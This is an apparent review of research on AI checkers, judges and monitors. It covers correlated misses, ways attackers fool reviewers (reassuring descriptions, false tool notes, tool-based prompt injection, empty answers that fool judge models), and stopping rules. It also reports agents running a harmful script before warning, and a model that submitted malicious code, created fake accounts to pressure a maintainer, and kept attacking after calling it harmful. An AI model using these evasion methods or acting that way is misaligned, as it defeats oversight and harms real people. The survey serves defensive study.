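An operator can't tell from the checker's own reports how many errors the generator and checker both miss. In one experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator on corrected versions of the answers its checker had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The checker had approved all the errors missing from its estimate, and only an independent answer key exposed them.

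### Does it help to bring in another company's model?

Two runs of one model don't miss exactly the same faults, so even a second reading by the same model has some value. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a checker with the same weights as the generator may catch its errors because it can look up evidence the generator never consulted, concentrate on a single claim, or compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. A different company's model is worth the trouble only if it adds more than a same-model checker does.

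There is decent evidence that they do. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of programs vote. Groups of five raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models helped, but even programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

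*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 21 open models check answers to nine sets of problems. It defined a checker's gain as the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, a little larger when it checked other models from the same family, and largest when it checked models from other families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. The advantage of checking other families may partly arise because, for a strong checker, those families include many weaker solvers, whose mistakes are easier to spot and whose scores leave more room to improve.

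*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models checking answers to questions about medical images are more likely to accept their own errors. It looked only at wrong answers, hid which model had written each one, and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily other checkers accepted each model's errors. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. This may come from shared misconceptions or from a bias towards its own work, but in either case a different model would have caught more of those errors.

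Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a setup a developer might use. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, and several models reviewed them. In the first run, Claude, in a fresh session, found 56 of the 150 errors, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, and 65 escaped both. If their misses had been independent, about 54 would have escaped both, so the correlation between their misses works out at 0.31.

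One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was only about four points ahead of two reviews by GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer, in which case it mattered less that it came from another company. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because the program that matched findings to errors compared them with descriptions in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English. On code, unlike on the tutorials, Claude's reviews scored higher than those of the other companies' models.

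#### Eight readings and a reversed result

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a product that requires a checker from a different company. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python functions for 540 short programming problems, attempting each problem twice. Dong kept the 110 functions that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set, along with 150 that passed both. Every defect in the sample had already got past the generator and the visible tests, so the sample is harder to check than model-written code in general.

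OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read each function together with its specification and the visible tests. A function counted as flagged if at least one reading reported a problem serious enough to block release. One reading caught 10.7% of the defects. Eight readings caught 30.0%, with the eighth still adding about two percentage points, but they also raised false alarms on 16.0% of the correct functions. The difficulty model would predict this slow increase in detection.

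Dong then replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the generator but from the same company. After eight readings, Claude had caught 4 of the 110 defects and GPT-5.6 Terra had caught 33, a difference of 26.4 percentage points. This gap alone does not show that another company's model is the better checker. Claude raised false alarms on only 3.3% of the correct functions, and it ranked ahead of Terra when Dong counted every finding, including those marked as advice.

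The last column of this table gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a function is correct. For the terminal agents, this factor was about 2.3.

| Checker and rule, eight readings | Defects flagged | Correct functions flagged | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blocking findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% | × 1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% | × 1.00 |
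| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | × 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | × 1.61 |

Claude's approval is worthless and GPT's is worth a little under the first rule, but Claude's is worth more than GPT's under the second. The models seem to differ mainly in how serious a problem must be before they block. A fair comparison would set both to the same false alarm rate, but none of the rules Dong tried gives Claude Sonnet a rate between 3.3% and 34.0%, so it can't be compared with GPT at 16%. Dong also devised the second rule as an exploration, after the findings had been recorded.

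The product also set Claude's temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time, while GPT's readings varied. Eight nearly identical readings can catch little more than one. The gap between the two models was 10.1 points after one reading and grew to 26.4 as GPT's readings accumulated. Because the model and the temperature setting changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

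The comparison also can't separate the effect of the company from that of the particular model. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, caught 32.7% of the defects in only four readings, with false alarms on 10.7% of correct functions. Combining twenty readings from GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku raised the detection rate to 48.2%, but false alarms rose to 36.0%, so a pass from the whole group multiplied the odds that a function was correct by only 1.24. I would not choose a checker's vendor based on these numbers.

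Some of the defects may have been impossible for any checker to catch. The twenty combined readings from GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku left 57 of the 110 defects unflagged. Two models that later examined these cases agreed that in 44 of them, the specification doesn't determine what the hidden tests require. No human confirmed their judgement, and other checkers did flag some of the ambiguous cases. Still, if a specification leaves out the rule, the generator and the checker both have to guess, and using a checker from a different vendor doesn't change that.

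## What changes when an attacker chooses what the checker sees?

The detection rates reported so far describe accidental faults, or faults that researchers planted without tailoring them to a particular checker. An attacker has no reason to submit a typical fault. If the billing project's checker catches 98% of ordinary mistakes but always misses a wrong leap-year rule, the attacker will submit one.

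Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the checker misses a fault of type $x$, and $P(x)$ the share of accidental faults that are of that type. The average miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate, is

$$\bar m = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x)$$

For an attacker who can produce any fault in a set $A$, the relevant number is the worst case:

$$m_{\max} = \max_{x \in A} m(x)$$

Suppose one accidental fault in 1,000 involves leap years, and the checker misses all of those and 2% of the others. Its average miss rate is then 2.1%, but its worst-case rate is 100%. Because $P(x)$ doesn't appear in the worst-case formula, a blind spot so rare that it barely affects the average can still let every attack through.

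The gap can be large even in very capable systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an experiment with KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, and training that opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained solely to beat opponents.

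### How many attempts does an attacker need?

An attacker who doesn't know the checker's blind spots can look for one by trial and error. If the checker misses each attempt independently with probability $m$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

If a checker misses 17% of faulty patches, an attacker with eight attempts gets at least one past it about 77% of the time ($1 - 0.83^8$). Keeping that chance below 5% would require a miss rate of no more than about 0.6%.

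Real attempts are often not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. In each row of this table, the first attempt passes 17% of the time.

| Relation between the attempts | At least one of eight passes |
|---|---|
| The verdict is the same every time | 17% |
| Misses have a correlation of 0.4 | 44% |
| Attempts are independent | 77% |
| The chance of passing rises by 5 points after each rejection | 97% |

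The first row describes a deterministic test that receives the same patch eight times. The second uses the difficulty model from the comparison of several checkers, in which some faults are easier to miss than others. A rejection therefore suggests that the next attempt with the same fault will fail too. An attacker can make the attempts closer to independent by trying a different fault each time. The last row describes an adaptive attacker, which can learn more from a reviewer that explains its objections, as a good code reviewer should.

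The calculation assumes that rejections have no consequences for the attacker, but a maintainer who receives seven suspicious patches from one account may block the account before the eighth. Repetition helps the defence instead if the project reviews each patch several times and rejects it after a single objection.

### Claims that arrive with the work

A checker usually reads more than the work itself. It may also receive a description of the change, a report from another program or an earlier verdict, and any of these can be wrong.

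Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, measured the effect of a single line in such a report. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report, and Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps. A separate auditor model read the reports and named the step where the defect had entered. An agent that noticed a problem could state which step it suspected, and Arslan deleted only that statement from the reports.

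| Model running the agents | Agents' suspicions | Auditor right, with conclusions | Auditor right, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

"Wrong" here means that no agent had named the true step. In those cases the auditor did much worse than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. When it read the original documentation instead of the reports, it found the true step in 60.3% of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, so a lack of ability alone does not explain its poor performance.

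These figures measure how well the auditor traced a defect it knew to exist, not how often it detected one. In a separate test, Arslan told the auditor that there might be no defect. It accused nobody in the 7,996 sound runs where no agent had complained. When an agent had raised a false alarm on a sound run, the auditor named an innocent party 34.4% of the time for the GPT agents and 62.6% for the Claude agents.

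Wrong conclusions also lowered the accuracy of a second auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Arslan removed these conclusions, its accuracy rose by 38.3 and 25.9 percentage points for the two sets of agents. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, the gains ranged from 8.5 to 39.0 points. In a simulated software-delivery chain, they were 47.7 and 61.1 points. The original deletion test was exploratory, but Arslan set the plans for the last two replications before collecting their data.

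Nobody attacked these agents, and their wrong conclusions were ordinary mistakes. Still, the results show how a feature that is harmless on average can be valuable to an attacker. Arslan writes the effect of deleting the conclusions as

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong})\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + P(\text{right})\,\Delta_{\text{right}}$$

By the table's numbers, deleting the agents' conclusions improves the auditor's accuracy once the agents are wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. The Claude agents were wrong in 27%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 63.2% with the conclusions and 63.5% without. If an attacker can write the conclusions, $P(\text{wrong})$ becomes 1, and keeping them lowers accuracy by about 27 points. This estimate is rough because the agents may have gone wrong mainly on cases that were hard to trace anyway.

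#### Reassurance works better than alarm

An auditor that can see the code can check claims about it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models do so. They tested eleven model configurations from four companies on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The models also received notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were false.

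False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for the supposedly missing check, find it and dispute the note. They were much less likely to test an assurance that the code was safe, so an attacker can more easily get a bad patch approved than a good one rejected.

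Arslan's auditor, by contrast, often accepted false alarms. It worked from reports and the initial documentation, where a claim may be harder to refute than in a short function. True notes raised the accuracy of Liu and Gao's models by only about two points, which could be chance. The pipeline therefore gained a new weakness and very little benefit.

Telling the models how to treat the notes did not reliably help, and the best such instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate call and showing the model which notes were false worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

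Context can sway a verdict even when it contains no claim about the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and varied the wording of the task, a supposed earlier verdict or the author's reputation. Switching between a reassuring and an alarming version shifted the results by an average of 33.2% for the wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the reputation. A few models moved in the opposite direction from the cue.

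The alarming versions made the models flag more vulnerable code and more safe code, without making them better at telling the two apart. The models often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the flaw. Prompting a checker to be suspicious is therefore a poor defence. An attacker needs only a reassuring cue, because getting code approved matters more to them than impairing the checker's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. In a demonstration against a simulated code-review system, Shahriar and colleagues suppressed detection of up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that the model had previously found.

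#### The same code under fifteen descriptions

The billing agent's maintainers would worry most about a stranger who submits a harmful patch with a plausible explanation. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight review agents. Each of the benchmark's 1,062 proposed code changes reintroduces a publicly known vulnerability under one of 15 kinds of misleading description. The reviewers could search the repository and inspect the change before deciding.

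False descriptions of code changes worked best when they relied on something the reviewer could not look up, such as an event outside the repository. With two such descriptions, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes. These agents did better when the description contradicted the code, because comparing the two exposed the lie. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust, though a coherent explanation sometimes persuaded GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 explicitly identified the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, so a reviewer can resist an attack without recognising it.

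The rejection rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because Melo and colleagues kept only the changes that at least one of two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved. Both models are also among the eight agents in the results, so this selection makes their results look worse.

Of the code changes that GLM-5 approved under its worst description, it had rejected more than 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. An attacker whose patch is rejected may therefore get another, partly independent attempt by rewriting the explanation and leaving the code unchanged.

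Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 LLM judges of harmful content and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when new information or a new definition of safety conflicted with their existing views. This could protect a judge against some false claims, but it also makes it harder for an operator to change the judge's standard.

### Material that arrives through tools

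An agent also reads the descriptions of its tools and the results those tools return. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside programs and data. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used this protocol to compare nine models inside the same agent software, with 25 types of attack in five versions each. Over 3,375 trials, the attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, ranging from 44.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% against Grok 4.3.

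| What the attacker influenced | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's task and other material given to the model | 58.3% |
| The software that connects the agent to its tools | 67.7% |
| The tools and the servers that provide them | 62.5% |
| The network connection between them | 71.4% |

Some of these attacks work regardless of what the model decides, because they act on software or connections it can't observe, so the averages describe the whole system. They can't be used to rank the four routes by difficulty, because each route covers a different set of attacks.

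Birhan and colleagues then added a self-critique step based on Reflexion. Before each action, the model reviewed what it had done so far and looked for signs of manipulation. Across six attacks and four models, the attacks' average success rate fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%. Over four runs, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently, with attacks succeeding 59.2% of the time instead of 67.5%. The benchmark counts only successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether the critique made the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

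Self-critique is at a disadvantage here because the model reviewing the record has already read the attacker's material and may have acted on it. Models can also be more lenient towards harmful patches they wrote themselves.

Screening material before the agent read it worked better than self-critique. Birhan and colleagues had a separate model read the user's task, the tool descriptions and the tool results first, and block anything suspicious. On eight attacks, this cut the average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. On the six that were also used in the self-critique experiment, the rate fell from 82.5% to 45.0%. The screening results come from a single run of each scenario, so small differences mean little, but this drop is more than ten times the average effect of self-critique.

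One attack on the network connection succeeded every time, with or without screening by the separate model, because the text the model screened contained no sign of the attack. Screening a tool's result also cannot undo what the tool did while it ran.

### Answers with nothing in them

The simplest thing an attacker controls is the answer itself. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that very short answers without a solution can fool a judge model. They were using the judge to train another model, and training collapsed because that model had learned to submit such answers, which the judge kept marking as correct.

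Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty answers on a range of judges and five question sets. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to say whether the submission matched it. This table compares their accuracy on an ordinary test of judging with how often they accepted the empty answers. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for a single answer on a single question set.

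| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

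Ordinary accuracy tells you almost nothing about the other two columns. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were nearly tied in accuracy, yet Qwen accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen model was less accurate than the larger one but much harder to fool. All of these general-purpose models are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they receive. One result supports this. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the submission and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On broader reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so judges solving the question themselves can't be the whole explanation.

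Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining was much more effective. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of answers that stopped before reaching any content, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, which had not appeared in the added examples, and their accuracy on ordinary answers did not fall.

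Using a panel of judges does not replace that repair if the judges share the weakness. *CARE* (2026) repeated the test with panels of small models, and a majority vote still accepted between 44% and 67% of the empty answers, depending on the type. CARE's own method estimates the judges' shared biases from correlations between their scores, then discounts those biases. This cut the acceptance rate to zero for two of the six types, but the rate for the other four remained between 37% and 50%.

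Judges that screen for harmful content show a similar gap between ordinary and worst-case results. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four such judges on 100 model outputs, half of them harmful. They then changed the outputs in three ways meant to mislead the judges, but left the harmful content in place.

| Safety judge | Harmful outputs missed, unmodified | Missed under the most effective of three modifications |
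|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 90% |

WildGuard performed best under ordinary conditions and worst under attack. Miss rates can also rise without a deliberate attack. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the outputs in a different style, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, although a human who labelled the rewritten outputs agreed almost perfectly with the original labels.

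### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

In the last table, the HarmBench classifier appears to be the most robust of the four judges, because none of the three modifications raised its miss rate above 24%. Eiras and colleagues then strengthened one of the modifications, and the same classifier's miss rate reached 94%. It had appeared robust because the first test didn't include a strong enough modification.

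A fixed test uses attacks collected before testing the defence and usually tries each one once. Liu and Gao mention two studies that suggest how much more effective attacks can become when attackers adapt them. Thornton found that misleading comments in code had no significant effect on leading models across 100 samples. Alexopoulos and colleagues refined misleading descriptions of code changes over several rounds and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities through production review systems. Their unrefined descriptions sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. The two studies attacked different systems through different material, so adaptation may not explain all of the difference in their results.

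Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look better than it is. In the screening experiment by Birhan and colleagues, screening cut the average success rate by about half, but an attacker would choose whichever attack still worked best. If we exclude the attack on the network connection, which screening could not affect, the most successful attack without screening worked in 95% of runs, and the most successful attack with screening worked in 70%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and the attacker could not revise an attack after it failed.

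The retrained judges' near-zero acceptance rates also come from ten fixed answers, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker searched for an eleventh designed to fool them. Melo and colleagues say that their one-shot design excludes attackers who revise a description after a rejection or split a harmful change across several submissions. The FAR.AI essay argued more generally in 2023 that defences had either been broken already or had not yet attracted a serious effort to break them.

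Reported attack success rates can also be too high, because in many studies another model decides whether the attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs that models had produced under attack, and found the judges only slightly better than chance. This was a hard test because it included only outputs that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four were right at most 30% of the time on outputs that all the others had misjudged.

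Repeated attempts magnify these errors. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 outputs per request, and a standard evaluation counts it as successful if the judge flags any of them. With that many outputs, the judge is likely to wrongly flag at least one as harmful, even if the model never produced anything dangerous. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

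## Does the agent act on what its check finds?

Detecting every attack does not protect users if the software around the model just logs the checker's flag and releases the patch anyway.

### One rule, switched on and off

In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) tested agents that write a plan, review it for safety and revise it, and let an attacker alter one step of the plan. Wang kept the reviewer the same and varied only the response to a flag. With a stopping rule on, any flag ended the run; otherwise, the software logged the flag and the agent continued.

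Across pooled runs of closed and open models, the attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time with the rule off and 10.8% with it on. A separate set covered five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 50 tasks. In that set, attack success rates ranged from 26.4% to 58.0% with the rule off and from 0% to 2.0% with it on. The rule wrongly stopped 4 of 250 runs (1.6%) on harmless tasks. The plans in those four runs all contained cautious wording, such as a reminder to check the user's permission.

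Repairing the plan had much less effect than stopping the run. With the stopping rule off, the agent still revised its plan after each review, but the attacker put the altered step back after every revision. Stopping the run prevents this because there are no later revisions to corrupt.

The rule was much less effective for two models on other sets of tasks. AgentDojo, listed in the table, is a public benchmark for attacks on agents.

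| Tasks | Model | Attacks succeed, rule off | Attacks succeed, rule on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 varied tasks | Grok-4.3 | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| 200 varied tasks | Four other closed models | 43.7% to 83.0% | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Grok-4 | 76.8% | 47.3% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3% | 2.5% |

Wang attributes both exceptions to verdicts that the software couldn't read, for instance because the model hedged. The software stopped only on a clear flag, so it continued when it couldn't read the verdict. In both cases, 87% of the runs with the rule on recorded no signal to stop. But the record would look the same if the model had judged the plan safe, so some of these attacks may have got through because the review missed them.

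Wang trained a small model to read unclear verdicts and decide whether the agent should stop. Keyword matching let through 15.0% of attacks, while the small model let through 2.6% with instructions alone and 0.7% after training. The verdicts in this test were artificial, and on one type of unclear verdict the trained model stopped every harmless task. When an adaptive attacker was allowed eight attempts, all four defences that Wang tested with the rule on failed more than half the time.

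GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded. On a sample of 50 examples, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If each judge had called half the runs successful, they would have disagreed on about one run in five. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but judging errors of that size are unlikely to explain a fall from 48.3% to 10.8%, especially because a stopped run counted as a failed attack without any judgement.

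The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary agents for two reasons. The attacker could write directly into the plan, which a stranger who files a bug report can't do. And when the attacker controlled only tool results, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with the rule off, so the rule had little to prevent. Birhan and colleagues had far more success attacking through tools, so the low figure may be due to weak attacks rather than to tool results being safe.

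The experiment also doesn't measure how often real agents ignore their own flags, because Wang set the software to ignore them whenever the rule was off. The evidence that products behave this way comes mainly from the code of two toolkits for building agents, AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16. Wang found no built-in setting in either that lets a critic's flag stop a run, although developers can add one. When Wang tested imitations of the two toolkits, adding the rule cut attack success from 74% to 24% in one and from 83% to 31% in the other.

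### Why the theory predicted too many successful attacks

Let $d$ be the detection rate and $e$ the enforcement rate, the probability that the software stops the run once the checker has raised a flag. Wang argues that the share of attacks that succeed, $A$, has a lower bound:

$$A \geq 1 - d\,e$$

Wang puts the detection rate at about 0.71. With the rule on, $e = 1$, so the theory predicts that at least 29% of attacks should succeed. The observed success rate was 10.8% (95% confidence interval 7% to 15%). This is below the predicted minimum and so contradicts the theory, though Wang counts it as support.

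The bound also fails when the stopping rule is off. If $e = 0$, every attack should succeed, but only 48.3% did. Wang explains this by saying that agents occasionally stop of their own accord, so $e$ is small but not zero. However, $e$ would have to be 0.73 to bring the bound down to 48.3%, meaning that agents without a stopping rule acted on nearly three-quarters of their flags.

The proof assumes that an attack succeeds unless a flag stops the run. In practice an agent may drop the altered step while revising the plan, or fail to carry it out. If $s$ is the share of attacks that succeed when nothing stops the run, the formula becomes

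$$A = s\,(1 - d\,e)$$

With the rule off, $e = 0$ and the formula gives $s = 0.483$. With the rule on, it predicts $0.483 \times 0.29 \approx 0.14$. This is within the observed interval. The same calculation for Wang's other experiments gives mixed results:

| Experiment | Rule off | Predicted with rule on | Observed with rule on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled set | 48.3% | 14% | 10.8% |
| 200 varied tasks, five models | 58.0% | 17% | 5.3% |
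| AgentDojo, three models | 56.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Imitation of AutoGen | 74% | 21% | 24% |
| Imitation of LangChain | 83% | 24% | 31% |

These predictions use a detection rate of 0.71 for every model and task, though the actual rate probably varies. On the 200 tasks, the checks must have stopped about 91% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The formula also assumes that the checker is as likely to flag attacks that would work as attacks that would fail anyway.

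The 29% figure also covers only one check per run. Wang's agents could review a plan several times, and each review gives them another chance to stop. If three reviews were independent, an attack would escape all of them with probability $0.29^3$, or about 2%. Wang's proof includes repeated reviews, so the 29% minimum could hold only for a single round.

Wang's main argument still holds after the correction. When $e = 0$, raising the detection rate from 71% to 90% leaves the attack success rate at 48.3%. When $e = 1$, the same improvement lowers it from 14% to about 5%. Improving the checker therefore gives no added protection from attacks if nothing acts on its verdict.

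### Warnings that come too late

An agent can act on what its check finds and still cause damage if it runs something before the result arrives. *APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests agents in shared office workspaces, includes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared helper program. The agent looked at the file's header, then sent the commands to run the program and to inspect it in the same message. The program had already downloaded and run a script from a remote server by the time the agent warned the user, but the agent still received full marks for the task.

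In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 5 found the problem and refused to continue, but only after running the program. GPT-6 Astra tried to read a file, failed, and ran it anyway. These individual cases show why the order of steps matters, but not how often agents behave this way. For the billing agent, a test that finishes after release can lead to a second patch, but it is too late to prevent the first wrong charge.

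### Can a model carry out an exact correction?

An agent that repairs its work instead of stopping has to work out the right change from the check's result. The terminal agents studied by Luo and colleagues fixed only about half of the errors their checks exposed, but a failed command doesn't usually state the exact change needed. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models with complete feedback.

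The models wrote short texts under strict rules. Some texts needed an exact number of words and certain phrases, some needed particular words in particular places, and others combined a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every violation and, if the length was wrong, how many words to add or remove. The same program decided when the text was correct, and each model could revise up to eight times.

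Averaged over the three types of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact-length tasks show how much of that success depended on repeated attempts:

| Model | First draft correct | After one revision | After four | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
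| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol repaired only 29% of its wrong drafts at the first attempt, although the program had reported exactly what was wrong. On the fourth revision it repaired 75% of the drafts that were still wrong, probably because each attempt had brought the text closer to the target. This differs from the earlier studies in which the repair rate fell with each round. An attacker who could use up the agent's time or budget after one revision would therefore hold GPT-5.6 Sol to 32.4% on these tasks.

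Differences in the first drafts don't explain the gaps between models. When Jiang and colleagues gave several small models the same drafts to revise, Llama 3.1 8B finished between 42.5 and 77.1 percentage points ahead of the others. In another test, they asked for length changes of different sizes to the same text. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20.

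Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. When two small models began to repeat themselves, Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the current draft and the feedback. The models then produced a new draft 42 and 49 percentage points more often, respectively, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

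The program never rejected a correct text and stopped as soon as it found one, so the models had no chance to break correct work. Real checks are less reliable. Counting words is also an unusual skill, so these rates may be a poor guide to how well models repair code. Still, the strongest models came close to perfect scores within eight revisions, so their failures on realistic tasks are probably due more to vague or missing feedback than to an inability to follow clear feedback.

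### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

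Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They recreated the moment just before it submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue its task from the summary and, separately, asked it about the target from the same summary.

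Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only made preparations. When the summary also contained a section with explicit instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, frequently continued even when they said this would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear just in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

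This failure differs from Wang's ignored flag, where the review took place inside the loop and the software discarded its result. Here, the researchers asked for the judgement separately. Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm, so in the others the model may never have made a judgement during the task that could be enforced.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether its target was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred from an instruction file for an AI coding tool that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers commonly use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they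 lacked the training data to test this. A stopping rule can't help if the agent's own review wrongly concludes that the attack is acceptable.

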